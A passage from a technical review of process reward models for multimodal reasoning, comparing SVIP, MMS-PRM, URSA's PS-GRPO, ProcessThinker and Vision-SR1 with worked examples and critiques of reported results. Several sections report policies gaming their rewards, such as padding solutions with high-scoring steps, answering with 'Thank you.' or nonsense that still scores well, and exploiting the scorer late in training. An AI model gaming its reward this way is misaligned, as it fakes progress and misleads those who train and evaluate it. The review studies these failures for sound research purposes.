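Two later proposals reward perception without a separate checking model, which could share the policy's errors. *PRPO* (2026) gives more credit to tokens that depend strongly on the image, and *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) combines this dependence with the policy's uncertainty about each token. But a misread number can depend on the image as strongly as a correct one, so dependence alone cannot show whether the bar is at 40 or 45.

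## Scoring each step on several criteria: SVIP and MMS-PRM

EVPV, Perceval and PaLMR check whether a solution matches the image, but a step that does can still be illogical or useless. SVIP and MMS-PRM therefore score each step on several criteria. SVIP derives three criteria from a computer program, while MMS-PRM has a model propose the criteria and rates each step mainly by its lowest score.

### Labels from a program

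Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program*, start from visual programming, in which a language model answers a question about an image by writing Python code that calls vision models. For the chart question, the code might read the first bar, read the second and subtract. GPT-4o mini writes the program one block at a time, with two alternatives for each block. SVIP runs the blocks and stores their results, and GPT-4o mini then describes each block and its results in words. Each description is one step and has the same three labels as its block.

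| Dimension | A block gets a positive label if | What the label can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The code runs without an error | Working code that does not help answer the question |
| Logic | It passes format checks and test cases for operations such as AND, OR and NOT | A valid operation that does not suit the question |
| Attribute | Other models confirm what its vision functions return | A misreading that the models share |

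Relevance has an unusual meaning here. Code that looks up the colour of the bars counts as relevant as long as it runs.

Suppose the vision model reads the first bar as 45. The block runs and returns a number, so its relevance and logic labels are positive, but its attribute label is negative if another model reads the bar as 40. The subtraction presumably passes all three checks because 55 − 45 is 10, so SVIP would penalize only the step that misread the bar.

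This can hide a wrong result. In one published failure, a step concludes that the sides of an isosceles right triangle measure 20, when the correct answer is 10, yet all three labels are positive. The step calculates correctly from an area of 200, so the mistake must be in the area itself.

The questions come from 24 types of task with single images, several images or video, and Gao and colleagues describe the method as adaptable to any visual task. The labels should be most informative when a question breaks down into operations that code can run, such as finding objects, counting them and comparing the counts. A program that names a landmark can do little more than pass the picture to a recognition model, which leaves almost no logic to test. The training set also provides little evidence about long chains of reasoning, because its 7,948 solutions contain 20,000 steps, or about 2.5 each.

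### How well SVIP's scorer works

Gao and colleagues trained a scorer, SVIP-Reward, with a separate attention head for each dimension to keep the three labels distinct. They tested it on 5,509 further steps labeled by the same procedure. Their check against human annotation found 83% similarity. The table shows how often each scorer matched the test labels.

| Scorer | Relevance | Logic | Attribute | Average |
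|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.2 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, prompted | 73.8 | 50.2 | 47.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 81.5 | 55.9 | 52.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, SVIP-Reward | 92.3 | 61.0 | 58.9 | 70.7 |

Each label is positive or negative, so random guessing would be right half the time. SVIP-Reward is only 9 to 11 points better than that on logic and attribute. Its high average comes largely from relevance, which may be easy to judge because a step based on failed code has no result to report.

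Reinforcement learning with SVIP-Reward brought Qwen2-VL-7B to 61.8% on MMMU and 60.6% on MathVista, compared with 60.7% and 59.6% using a reward model with ordinary fine-tuning. Using SVIP-Reward to choose among four candidates for each step raised the same model's MMMU accuracy from 54.1% to 61.3%. However, the paper's training results list the untrained model at 58.5% on MMMU, not 54.1%. For the smaller InternVL2.5-2B, the two baselines are 59.4% and 40.9%. The size of the gain on MMMU therefore depends heavily on which baseline is right.

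The method chooses the step with the most positive labels and breaks ties by relevance, then logic, then attribute. Among candidates with one negative label, it therefore prefers the one whose attribute label is negative. For example, it would choose working, logical code that misreads a bar in a chart over code that reads the bar correctly but has a logical fault.

When the team merged the three labels into one that was positive only if all three were, the average score on the test steps fell from 70.7 to 66.8. Keeping the labels separate but removing the special attention layer gave a score of 67.2, so separate labels seem to help mainly when the scorer has a way to keep them apart.

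### A tree of criteria

SVIP's three criteria are the same for every question. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization*, let the criteria vary from step to step. They object that most PRMs give each step a single score, so good logic can make up for a false claim about the image.

The MMS-PRM method uses Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct, an open vision-language model, to read sampled solutions and propose up to five criteria for each. An embedding model turns each criterion into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that criteria with similar meanings have similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups the criteria into a tree, with broad ones such as "visually grounded" at the top and narrow ones such as "accurately references bar #3" below.

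For each step, the method selects the broad criterion that seems most important. A model writes narrower criteria for it, and a filter removes those too far in meaning from the broad one. The Qwen model then scores the step from 1 to 10 on each remaining criterion, and a program rescales each score s to (s − 1)/9 to put it between 0 and 1.

The filter keeps only criteria close to a single broad criterion, so it may leave part of a mixed step unscored. For example, step 4 of the chart question rereads a bar and gives the answer. If the method selects "visually grounded" for this step, it may never score the calculation.

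*Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) built a very similar tree for text, using the same embedding model and clustering algorithm. Yin and colleagues extracted criteria by asking a judge why one output was better than another. When DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, judged steps on PRMBench, their tree raised its score from 69.5 to 76.5. This supports using criteria that change, at least for text, but Yin and colleagues combined the scores differently.

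### Scoring by the worst criterion

Suppose a step has M criteria with scores v₁ to v_M, and each criterion has a target z. Lv and colleagues measure how far each score falls short of its target. The combined score is

g = −max(zⱼ − vⱼ) − ρ Σ(zⱼ − vⱼ),

where the first term takes the largest shortfall and the second adds a small penalty for all the shortfalls together. They set ρ to 0.1.

For example, suppose two chains are scored on three criteria, each with a target of 1. The uneven chain scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, so its shortfalls are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and its combined score is −0.8 − 0.1 × 1.0 = −0.9. The even chain scores 0.6 on all three, so each shortfall is 0.4, and its combined score is −0.4 − 0.1 × 1.2 = −0.52. The even chain ranks higher, although its average of 0.6 is lower than the uneven chain's 0.67.

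When all the targets are equal, the largest shortfall always belongs to the lowest score, and the formula simplifies to

g = min(vⱼ) + ρ Σvⱼ − z(1 + ρM).

If the number of criteria is fixed, the last part is the same for every candidate. The main term therefore just ranks candidates by their lowest score, and the target's value does not affect the ranking.

This matters because the method updates its targets during the search, making the largest shortfall the next target for every criterion. With the uneven chain, each new target would be 0.8. The combined scores become −0.64 for the uneven chain and −0.26 for the even one, so the even chain's lead stays at 0.38. The formula makes the search concentrate on the weakest criterion with any equal targets, although Lv and colleagues attribute this to the update.

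The number of criteria matters if it differs between candidates. With a target of 1, a step that scores 0.6 on three criteria gets −0.52, and one that scores 0.6 on four gets −0.56. The second step ranks lower only because the judge scored it on more criteria.

A tree search uses these scores to explore solutions of at most ten steps, with three candidates for each next step. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains a policy on pairs of better and worse solutions from the search. Training begins with short, high-scoring solutions and moves on to harder ones.

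To rank whole solutions for this training, the method averages each criterion over all the steps, then applies the worst-criterion rule. In the chart question, the misreading might score 0.1 for truth to the image and the other three steps 1, which gives an average of 0.775. Because the averaging comes first, good steps can still make up for a bad one, even though a strong criterion can no longer make up for a weak one.

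A correct answer can make up for even more. A solution's final score is half its combined criterion score, plus half a point if the answer is right. The uneven chain would get 0.05 with a right answer, while the even chain would get −0.26 with a wrong one. With three criteria and a target of 1, combined scores run from −1.3 to 0, and a solution with a wrong answer can outrank one with a right answer only if its combined score is more than 1 point higher. The worst criterion therefore mostly affects the ranking of solutions that are both right or both wrong.

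### How much MMS-PRM improves the policy

The policy starts from InternVL2.5-MPO, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on written solutions raised its average on six benchmarks from 69.4% to 71.0%, and MMS-PRM raised it to 73.0%. On ChartQA, accuracy fell from 88.3% after fine-tuning to 87.2% with MMS-PRM.

Lv and colleagues tested parts of the method on M3CoT, a benchmark of multi-step questions with images:

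| Version | Accuracy on M3CoT |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 67.4 |
| With criterion scores | 70.1 |
| With criterion scores and worst-criterion search | 73.6 |
| DPO without search | 71.2 |
| Search with a weighted sum of the criteria | 75.3 |
| Full method | 79.7 |

The full method gains 12.3 points over fine-tuning in these figures, but 4.0 points in the paper's main comparison. There, InternVL2.5-MPO scores 75.7 after fine-tuning, and 67.4 is the score of a different fine-tuned model, LLaVA-NeXT. A different set of test questions is unlikely to explain the mismatch, since the full method scores 79.7 in both places.

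The mismatch also weakens the case for the worst-criterion rule. If all the versions started from InternVL2.5-MPO, search with a weighted sum did slightly worse than fine-tuning alone. If the partial versions started from LLaVA-NeXT, the scores of 75.3 and 79.7 come from different base models. The table also does not show whether the weighted-sum version included DPO. If it did not, the matching comparison is with the worst-criterion search at 73.6, which the weighted sum beat by 1.7 points.

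A more useful comparison is the earlier method in *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* by Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind VRPRM. They used the same starting model, the same fine-tuning data and three rounds of DPO. Their PRM gives each step a single score, and they ranked solutions by a weighted sum of the average step score and a score for the answer. Their policy reached 81.0% on M3CoT and averaged 73.4% on the six benchmarks, slightly more than MMS-PRM. MMS-PRM was ahead only on MMStar, by 65.2% to 63.5%. Lv and colleagues do not include this result in their published comparison.

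MMS-PRM has the practical advantage that its judge needs no training, whereas Chen and colleagues trained a 38-billion-parameter PRM on 200,000 labelled examples. MMS-PRM may therefore achieve a similar result with less preparation, though it still needs a 32-billion-parameter judge during the search.

Another experiment varied the number of criteria per step:

| Average criteria per step | MathVista | M3CoT | ChartQA |
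|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 65.8 | 74.1 | 86.4 |
| 2.1 | 66.9 | 76.3 | 87.1 |
| 3.4 | 68.2 | 78.8 | 88.4 |
| 4.2 | 70.1 | 79.7 | 87.2 |

With one criterion, the average and the minimum are the same, so the first row shows the method with no criteria to balance against each other. Scores rise from there to 3.4 criteria, which supports using several but does not show how best to combine them. The last row is less certain because its MathVista score is 70.1, while the main comparison lists 67.5 for the full method. The M3CoT and ChartQA scores match. If 67.5 is correct, scores on two of the three benchmarks fell between 3.4 and 4.2 criteria.

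Lv and colleagues also compared the lowest criterion scores of the solutions each search produced. Worst-criterion search gave higher minimums than weighted-sum search with the same judge and budget. This confirms that worst-criterion search raises the score it optimises, but only human labels could show whether the reasoning is more faithful to the image.

### When the lowest score is a mistake

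A minimum is sensitive to a single bad judgement. If the uneven chain deserves 0.9 on every criterion but the judge wrongly gives it 0.2 on one, the rule rejects the better chain. Lv and colleagues present the second term of their formula, which counts all the shortfalls, as the remedy.

At ρ = 0.1, that term is too weak to help in this example. The uneven chain scores −0.8 − ρ and the even chain −0.4 − 1.2ρ, so the uneven chain scores higher only if ρ is greater than 2, twenty times the value they used. At that strength, the formula would behave much like an average. The term is useful for breaking ties. For example, it correctly ranks a chain with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 above one with 0.6, 0.6, 0.6.

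More criteria create more chances for error, just as more steps do. If a judge wrongly gives a very low score 5% of the time, independently for each criterion, a sound step scored on four criteria receives at least one such score 19% of the time.

Averaging each criterion's scores over the steps reduces the effect of a mistaken score, but also that of a real error in the reasoning. During the search, the method scores steps one at a time, so averaging can't reduce the effect of a mistaken score.

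Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, propose limiting extreme scores instead. Working with text, they clip each score to a range based on the typical low and high scores in the current group of answers, then average the criteria. This method ranked answers more accurately than the alternatives they tested. Clipping limits the damage from a judge's mistake, but it also softens the penalty for a real failure.

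They also found that equally weighted criteria can have unequal influence, because a judge separates good answers from bad ones more sharply on some criteria than on others. Taking the lowest score could make this worse. If the judge uses the whole scale for truth to the image but rarely scores clarity below 7, clarity will seldom be the lowest score and will hardly affect the result.

### Alternatives to the average and the minimum

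Yin and colleagues use Pareto dominance, preferring one candidate to another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This requires no weights, but it often leaves the two unranked. If scores were random and independent, one of two candidates would dominate the other half the time with two criteria, but only one time in eight with four.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead sorts the criteria by importance, into essential and additional ones. The reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if at least two are only partly satisfied. The table shows the result of each rule for the two chains, assuming at most one criterion is essential.

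| Rule | Uneven chain (0.9, 0.9, 0.2) | Even chain (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | Preferred chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 0.60 | Uneven |
| Worst criterion, ρ = 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.52 | Even |
| Pareto dominance | Not dominant | Not dominant | Neither |
| Average with an essential criterion | 0 if the low score is on it, otherwise 0.67 | 0.60 | Depends on the criterion |

Evidence from text suggests the choice can matter a great deal in reinforcement learning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a weighted sum of criteria. The policy's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria that assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient. The policy had learned to earn points with easy advice while missing or burying the crucial recommendation.

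The team then grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if all its criteria held, which recovered a third of the loss. Asking the judge for one overall score on the whole list recovered nearly 40% of the loss, so the strict grouping rule was not the only change that helped. The team's final method, which also cancels a group's credit for specified failures, scored 36.8, still well below the untrained model.

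*MatrixReward* (2026), which also deals with open-ended text, found a smaller advantage for a rule between these extremes. The rule compares an answer's scores on all the criteria with ideal sets of scores. It averaged 63.0 across four results, against 59.8 for a weighted average.

For reasoning over images, the main problem with a plain minimum is that it treats all criteria as equally serious. The criteria in MMS-PRM include conciseness as well as agreement with the image, so a correct but wordy reading of a chart could score lower than a concise reading that is slightly wrong. Marking agreement with the image as essential would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which criteria are essential, because clustering them by meaning does not show how important they are.

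## Using step scores in reinforcement learning: URSA and ProcessThinker

In reinforcement learning, unlike in best-of-N selection, the policy adapts to the scorer. If solutions with a particular flaw score highly, the policy produces more of them with each update, and it may eventually write solutions unlike any in the scorer's training data.

Several teams have observed this, mostly with text. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) describes PRMs as effective for selection, but when a PRM supplied the training reward, its scores rose steadily while task performance did not improve. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward on validation tasks kept rising after the success rate peaked and began to fall. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a policy trained only on PRM scores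 learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that still scored highly.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, explain how an answer that contains no solution can score well. Their policy, trained on text mathematics, began answering problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." A PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it scores such a line as a harmless opening even when no solution follows.

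### How the reward depends on length

The rule for combining step scores can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose every step of a solution scores 0.8 and the estimated chance of success before the first step was 0.5.

| Rule | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Average score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lowest score | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sum of the gains | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the policy can double it by writing twice as many steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) found that PRM rewards led a policy to repeat unnecessary steps. To counter this, it capped high step rewards and used differences between neighbouring scores.

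Averaging step scores is neutral toward the length of a chain only if the scores stay level. If five steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the average is 0.76, and stopping after the third step raises it to 0.9. Padding can also raise the average. A chain with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 averages 0.55, but adding three harmless remarks that each score 0.9 brings it to 0.76.

Cheng and colleagues compared rewarding the sum of the step scores with rewarding the lowest one. In one of their examples, the sum made the opening planning steps more likely and the flawed steps that followed less likely, so the policy could learn to plan without solving anything. Training with the sum collapsed at training step 25. Training with the lowest score stayed stable for more than 200 training steps, but the policy began to exploit the PRM at step 270. Checking final answers for a tenth of the problems kept training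 stable.

### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The sum of gains is a special case of an older result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards can guide a learner without changing what it should finally do. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the task's own reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

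for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. In a reasoning chain, a state is the question plus the steps written so far. If Φ is the continuation estimate and γ is 1, F is the gain of a step.

In the proof, the potentials between the current state and the end cancel, as the estimates do in a sum of gains. The expected future reward therefore changes by −Φ(s) whichever step the policy generates next, so the best next step stays the same.

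The theorem requires that the potential depend only on the state and that F use the same discount as the task. Without discounting, every chain must also eventually end, and the potential of the end state must be zero. Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling the original, may make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the task.

In lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment that broke these conditions. The experimenters rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. A model that pads its solution with high-scoring steps exploits its reward in much the same way.

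The condition on the end state matters when a PRM supplies the potential. If a finished solution keeps its PRM score of 0.9, the gains add up to 0.9 − Φ(start), so the policy gets more reward for ending with a solution that the PRM scores highly. Setting the final potential to zero removes this incentive, because the gains then add up to −Φ(start) for every answer to the question. The gains in the chart example are harmless without this change because their last estimate is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so adding them to an outcome reward only gives the outcome more weight.

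Because the guarantee keeps the best policy the same, a right answer reached through a misreading remains as good as one reached soundly. Gains may help a policy learn faster, but a designer who wants to favor sound reasoning has to change what counts as the best policy, as URSA does.

### URSA's two sources of step labels

In *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) developed URSA, a method for training models to solve mathematics questions with images. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter policy, URSA-8B, on about a million written solutions. They then used two methods to build DualMath-1.1M, a set of solutions with labelled steps.

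The larger part starts from about 553,000 wrong solutions by URSA-8B. A binary search locates the first error in each. The policy writes 16 continuations from the middle step. If any reaches the right answer, the search moves to the later half, and otherwise to the earlier half. This takes far fewer continuations than testing every step. With correct solutions added, this part has 773,000 samples.

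The search has the same weakness as continuation labels. Suppose the chart solution stopped after its third step and answered 10. Some continuations from the misreading still reach the correct answer, so the search would almost certainly miss the misreading and identify the subtraction as the error.

The other part of the dataset, about 302,000 samples, contains perception errors inserted on purpose. Gemini 1.5 Flash takes a correct solution, changes a value read from the image to a similar one, and continues the reasoning to a wrong answer. In a published example, the point (−3, −8) on a curve becomes (−3, −7). The altered step and all later ones get negative labels. In the chart question, this method could change 40 to 45 and would correctly mark where the error occurs. But it would also label the correct reading of the second bar as wrong, because that step comes later.

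On MathVerse, a scorer trained on both the inserted misreadings and the located errors reached 55.0% accuracy when choosing among 32 solutions by URSA-8B, compared with 50.7% for a majority vote. Removing the misreadings from the training data lowered accuracy to 53.9%, and removing the located errors lowered it to 53.0%. Each removal also shrank the training set, so these differences reflect the amount of data as well as its kind.

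### What happened when the step scores became the reward

Luo and colleagues tried two ways of using these scores in GRPO. One added a solution's average step score to its outcome reward, and the other gave each step its own advantage. Both produced lower test accuracy than plain GRPO, and the responses became shorter, with fewer steps.

The team traces the shortening to the training labels. In a wrong solution, the labels are negative for the steps after the first error, so the scorer learned to give low scores late in a solution. Averaging these scores rewards stopping early, as in the example above. In the failures the team describes, the policy carefully restated the given conditions and then drew a wrong conclusion from them.

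The formula for the version with step advantages has a further problem, which the team does not discuss. It multiplies each step's score by the normalised average score of the whole solution, then adds the usual outcome advantage. The normalised average is negative for a solution that scores below the rest of its group. If it is −1, a good step with a score of 0.9 receives −0.9 from the multiplication, while a bad step with a score of 0.1 receives only −0.1. In weak solutions, this part of the reward therefore discourages the good steps most. The failure of this version is weak evidence about how better-designed step rewards would perform.

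### PS-GRPO: lowering the reward of a doubtful right answer

During training, the scorer remained good at choosing among solutions and at spotting errors, even though its scores made a poor reward. Luo and colleagues concluded that changes in the scores within a solution were more trustworthy than their level. Their method, PS-GRPO, looks for the largest relative fall between neighbouring step scores p:

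δ = max (pⱼ − pⱼ₊₁) / pⱼ.

The reward for the whole answer is then

- 1 if the answer is right and δ < ρ,
- 1 − γ if the answer is right and δ ≥ ρ,
- 0 if the answer is wrong.

The team set ρ to 0.3 and γ, which here is the size of the penalty and not a discount factor, to 0.5. A right answer loses half its reward if the score falls by 30% or more from one step to the next. A wrong answer earns nothing, however high its steps score, and adding steps cannot raise any answer's reward above 1.

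GRPO compares each answer with its group, so the effect of the penalty depends on the other answers. In these groups of four, a flagged answer is correct but has such a drop in its step scores.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages with PS-GRPO | Advantages with plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right, one flagged, two wrong | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| Three right, one flagged | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
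| Two flagged, two wrong | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

On a hard question, training still reinforces a correct answer that was flagged. When every answer to an easy question is correct, training discourages the flagged ones, whereas plain GRPO would provide no training signal. The penalty has no effect if all the correct answers are flagged.

The rule is meant to catch answers like one from a geometry problem, in which the model writes "Let me guess that the perimeter of DBE is equal to AB" and guesses right. The misreading in the chart question would be harder to catch because it comes in the first step, and the paper defines no earlier score from which to measure a drop. If the scorer gave the misreading 0.4 and the next steps about the same, the chain would earn the full reward.

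As with other step scorers, longer solutions are also more likely to trigger a false alarm, and here a single false alarm halves a correct solution's reward.

### How PS-GRPO compares with plain GRPO

Luo and colleagues trained models with PS-GRPO and plain GRPO on the same 15,000 questions, with eight answers each. They report that, across six benchmarks, PS-GRPO improved on URSA-8B by a relative 6.8% and plain GRPO by 3.1%. PS-GRPO raised the average score from 54.7% to 58.2%, a relative gain of 6.4%, slightly below the reported figure. Plain GRPO reached about 56.4%, close to two percentage points less than PS-GRPO.

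The constants matter. The table gives averages over the same six benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores.

| Penalty γ | Threshold ρ | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 57.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 58.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 57.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 55.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 57.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 57.3 |

With γ at 1, a flagged right answer earns no more reward than a wrong one, and the method does slightly worse than plain GRPO. Every other setting beats plain GRPO, by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The best figure is probably a little too high, since the team compared the settings on the same benchmarks used for the final result.

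It is less certain that the penalty falls on unsound reasoning. The team checked the flags by counting how often flagged solutions had wrong answers, but the penalty applies only to solutions with right answers, where a false alarm does the most harm. Having people judge the flagged solutions with right answers would show how many had flawed reasoning.

### ProcessThinker: scoring steps without a trained scorer

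*ProcessThinker* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a learned PRM, whose errors a policy could exploit. During training, it scores each step by its continuation estimate, based on four continuations by the current policy. The process reward is the average score over at most six steps. The paper applies the method to questions about video, but it would work the same way for images.

The policy starts from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. It first learns from 19,000 solutions that a larger model rewrote with marked steps. Reinforcement learning then uses only 1,250 questions.

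The process reward is an average, so each response receives a single number, and GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage. PS-GRPO does the same. Both methods use step scores to grade whole answers, so neither gives the misreading in the chart question less credit than its later correction.

The average still distinguishes solutions that are correct throughout from those that fix an earlier mistake. The four estimates in the chart question average 0.41, whereas a solution with both bars read correctly from the start might average close to 1.

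### Whether the step bonus invites padding

Wu and colleagues add a reward for correct formatting and a bonus for using more than the minimum number of steps. For a response with K steps, the bonus is

B(K) = α √[(K − Kₘᵢₙ) / (Kₘₐₓ − Kₘᵢₙ)],

which rises from 0 to α as K goes from the minimum to the maximum. The square root makes the first extra step worth the most. A response with too many steps breaks the format rule and gets no reward at all, so the policy cannot earn more by adding steps without limit.

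A second rule is meant to deny the bonus to weak solutions. If the average step score is below 0.5, −B(K) replaces the process reward. This cancels the bonus when training uses only the process reward, but half the bonus remains when process and outcome rewards count equally and a response fails only one of the two tests.

Within these limits, padding can increase the reward substantially. The chart solution averages 0.41, so it fails the test and receives only the formatting reward, even though its answer is right. Restating the answer in two more steps, each with an estimate of 1, would add nothing to the solution but would raise the average to 0.60. The response would then pass and receive 0.60 plus a larger bonus.

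Whether the trained policy learned to do this is unknown. Wu and colleagues do not report how many steps it wrote, and they did not train a version without the bonus. All the versions in their comparison include it:

| Version | Video-MMMU | MMVU | VideoMathQA | LongVideoBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.9 | 65.6 | 25.2 | 71.5 | 56.3 |
| After learning the step format | 58.8 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 68.5 | 53.8 |
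| Outcome reward only | 60.8 | 67.4 | 27.9 | 74.2 | 57.6 |
| Outcome and process rewards | 61.7 | 67.5 | 27.9 | 74.6 | 57.9 |
| Process reward only | 63.3 | 68.5 | 31.7 | 75.4 | 59.7 |

Learning the step format made the model worse, but reinforcement learning more than made up for the loss. Training with only the process reward worked best, scoring 2.2 points higher than training with the outcome reward. Wu and colleagues conclude that an outcome reward gives too little information about long solutions.

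Extra sampling could also explain the lead. Every continuation ends with a check of the final answer, so "process only" training still depends on outcomes. With four responses per question, six steps per response and four continuations per step, it can check up to 96 additional answers per question, while the outcome version checks four. A fair test would let the outcome version use the same computing power on more responses or more questions.

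Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed for this sampling can cancel the savings from using little data. They also warn that the scores are noisy. If the true chance of success is one half, an estimate from four continuations has a standard error of 0.25. Averaging over six steps reduces the standard error to about 0.10, which is still enough to push many solutions over or under the 0.5 threshold by luck.

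Another team's comparison gives ProcessThinker mixed support. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tested it alongside three other methods that reward intermediate steps, at two model sizes. All four beat a GRPO baseline on image tasks but scored close to it on video, where Wu and colleagues had found their gains.

### When direct step scores helped

The failures in URSA do not rule out using a PRM's scores as the reward. In their study of chain-of-step reasoning, Chen and colleagues trained with their weighted sum of step and answer scores, with only 20% of the weight on the steps. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks for a policy based on LLaVA-NeXT, an open vision-language model.

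| Reward | Preference training (DPO) | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None, fine-tuning only | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| Whether the answer is right | 60.5 | 61.2 |
| PRM score for the answer | 60.0 | Not tested |
| PRM scores for steps and answer | 61.8 | 63.0 |

As a reward, the PRM worked slightly worse than the true answer when it scored only the answer, but better when it also scored the steps. The steps therefore seem to have contained useful information.

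When preference training used outcomes alone, solutions grew longer each round. With the PRM, they first became shorter, as in URSA, and later grew slowly. Accuracy rose here, so shorter solutions alone are not a sign of reward hacking. Chen and colleagues argue that the quality of the steps matters more than their number for questions about images.

Several differences could explain why their policy improved while URSA's declined. They gave step scores a small weight, their PRM was much larger than the policy, and half of its labels came from a judge model. They also trained only briefly, for three rounds of DPO or 100 steps of GRPO. The policy that Cheng and colleagues trained on lowest step scores began to exploit its PRM only at step 270, so the policy that improved might have done the same in a longer run.

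Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested the effect of timing directly in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools, a task that can take more than 60 turns. A judge model scored each turn, and a different model helped score the finished edit. In one version the turn scores kept a weight of 0.5 for all 50 updates, while in another the weight fell to zero between updates 20 and 30.

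| Training reward | Overall score | Average turns | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and turn scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and turn scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 56.9 | 6.2% |

When turn scores had a fixed weight, the policy inspected more images and checked itself more often, which the judge rewarded, but it frequently ran out of turns before delivering anything. Turn scores kept rising while outcomes fell. Removing the turn scores partway through training avoided most of this and kept some of the early benefit. The advantage over outcome rewards came mainly from the longest type of task, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. On the other three types, the averages were 0.568 and 0.559.

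Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight version went wrong, so another task would probably need a different schedule. Reducing the weight to zero also makes the outcome the sole objective again, which is roughly in line with the theorem of Ng and colleagues. The reward therefore does not discourage right answers that rest on a misreading during the last 20 updates.

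## Separate rewards for seeing and reasoning: Vision-SR1, MoCA and PDCR

Where PS-GRPO and ProcessThinker grade the whole answer, Vision-SR1, MoCA and PDCR give perception and reasoning separate rewards.

Vision-SR1 and MoCA both judge perception by whether a model can answer the question from the policy's description of the image, without seeing the image. The description passes if the model answers correctly. For the chart question, "the bars are at 40 and 55" would pass because it leads to the correct answer, 15, while "the bars are at 45 and 55" would fail because it leads to 10. The test needs only the reference answer, so nobody has to label descriptions, and no model has to check claims against the image as in EVPV and Perceval.

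### Vision-SR1: the policy tests itself

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which described the tendency towards "thinking over seeing", uses the same model for both parts of the test. In the first pass, the model receives the image and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. In the second pass, it answers again from the question and the description alone. Each correct answer earns a reward, and the method normalises the two passes' rewards separately and weights them equally in training. The second pass lengthens training by about a quarter, from 10.5 to 13 hours for 20 steps.

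The published formulas leave it unclear whether the description is rewarded for passing. They apply the second reward to the new reasoning and answer the model writes in the second pass. The description comes from the first pass, and the paper gives it the reward for the first answer. If the training code follows the formulas, the second reward mainly teaches the model to reason from descriptions. Results on text-only tests fit this reading. Compared with training on answers alone, Vision-SR1 raised the larger Qwen model from 53.4% to 56.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and from 68.2% to 70.8% on MATH-500.

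To measure the effect on questions with images, Li and colleagues trained each model on the same 47,000 questions with and without the second reward. These are averages over seven benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before training | Answer reward only | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For the two Qwen models, ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement, and the second reward adds about 1.5 points. *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison on newer models with the same data and finds similar gains, from 46.5 to 47.9 for Qwen3-VL-2B and from 57.0 to 58.2 for Qwen3-VL-4B.

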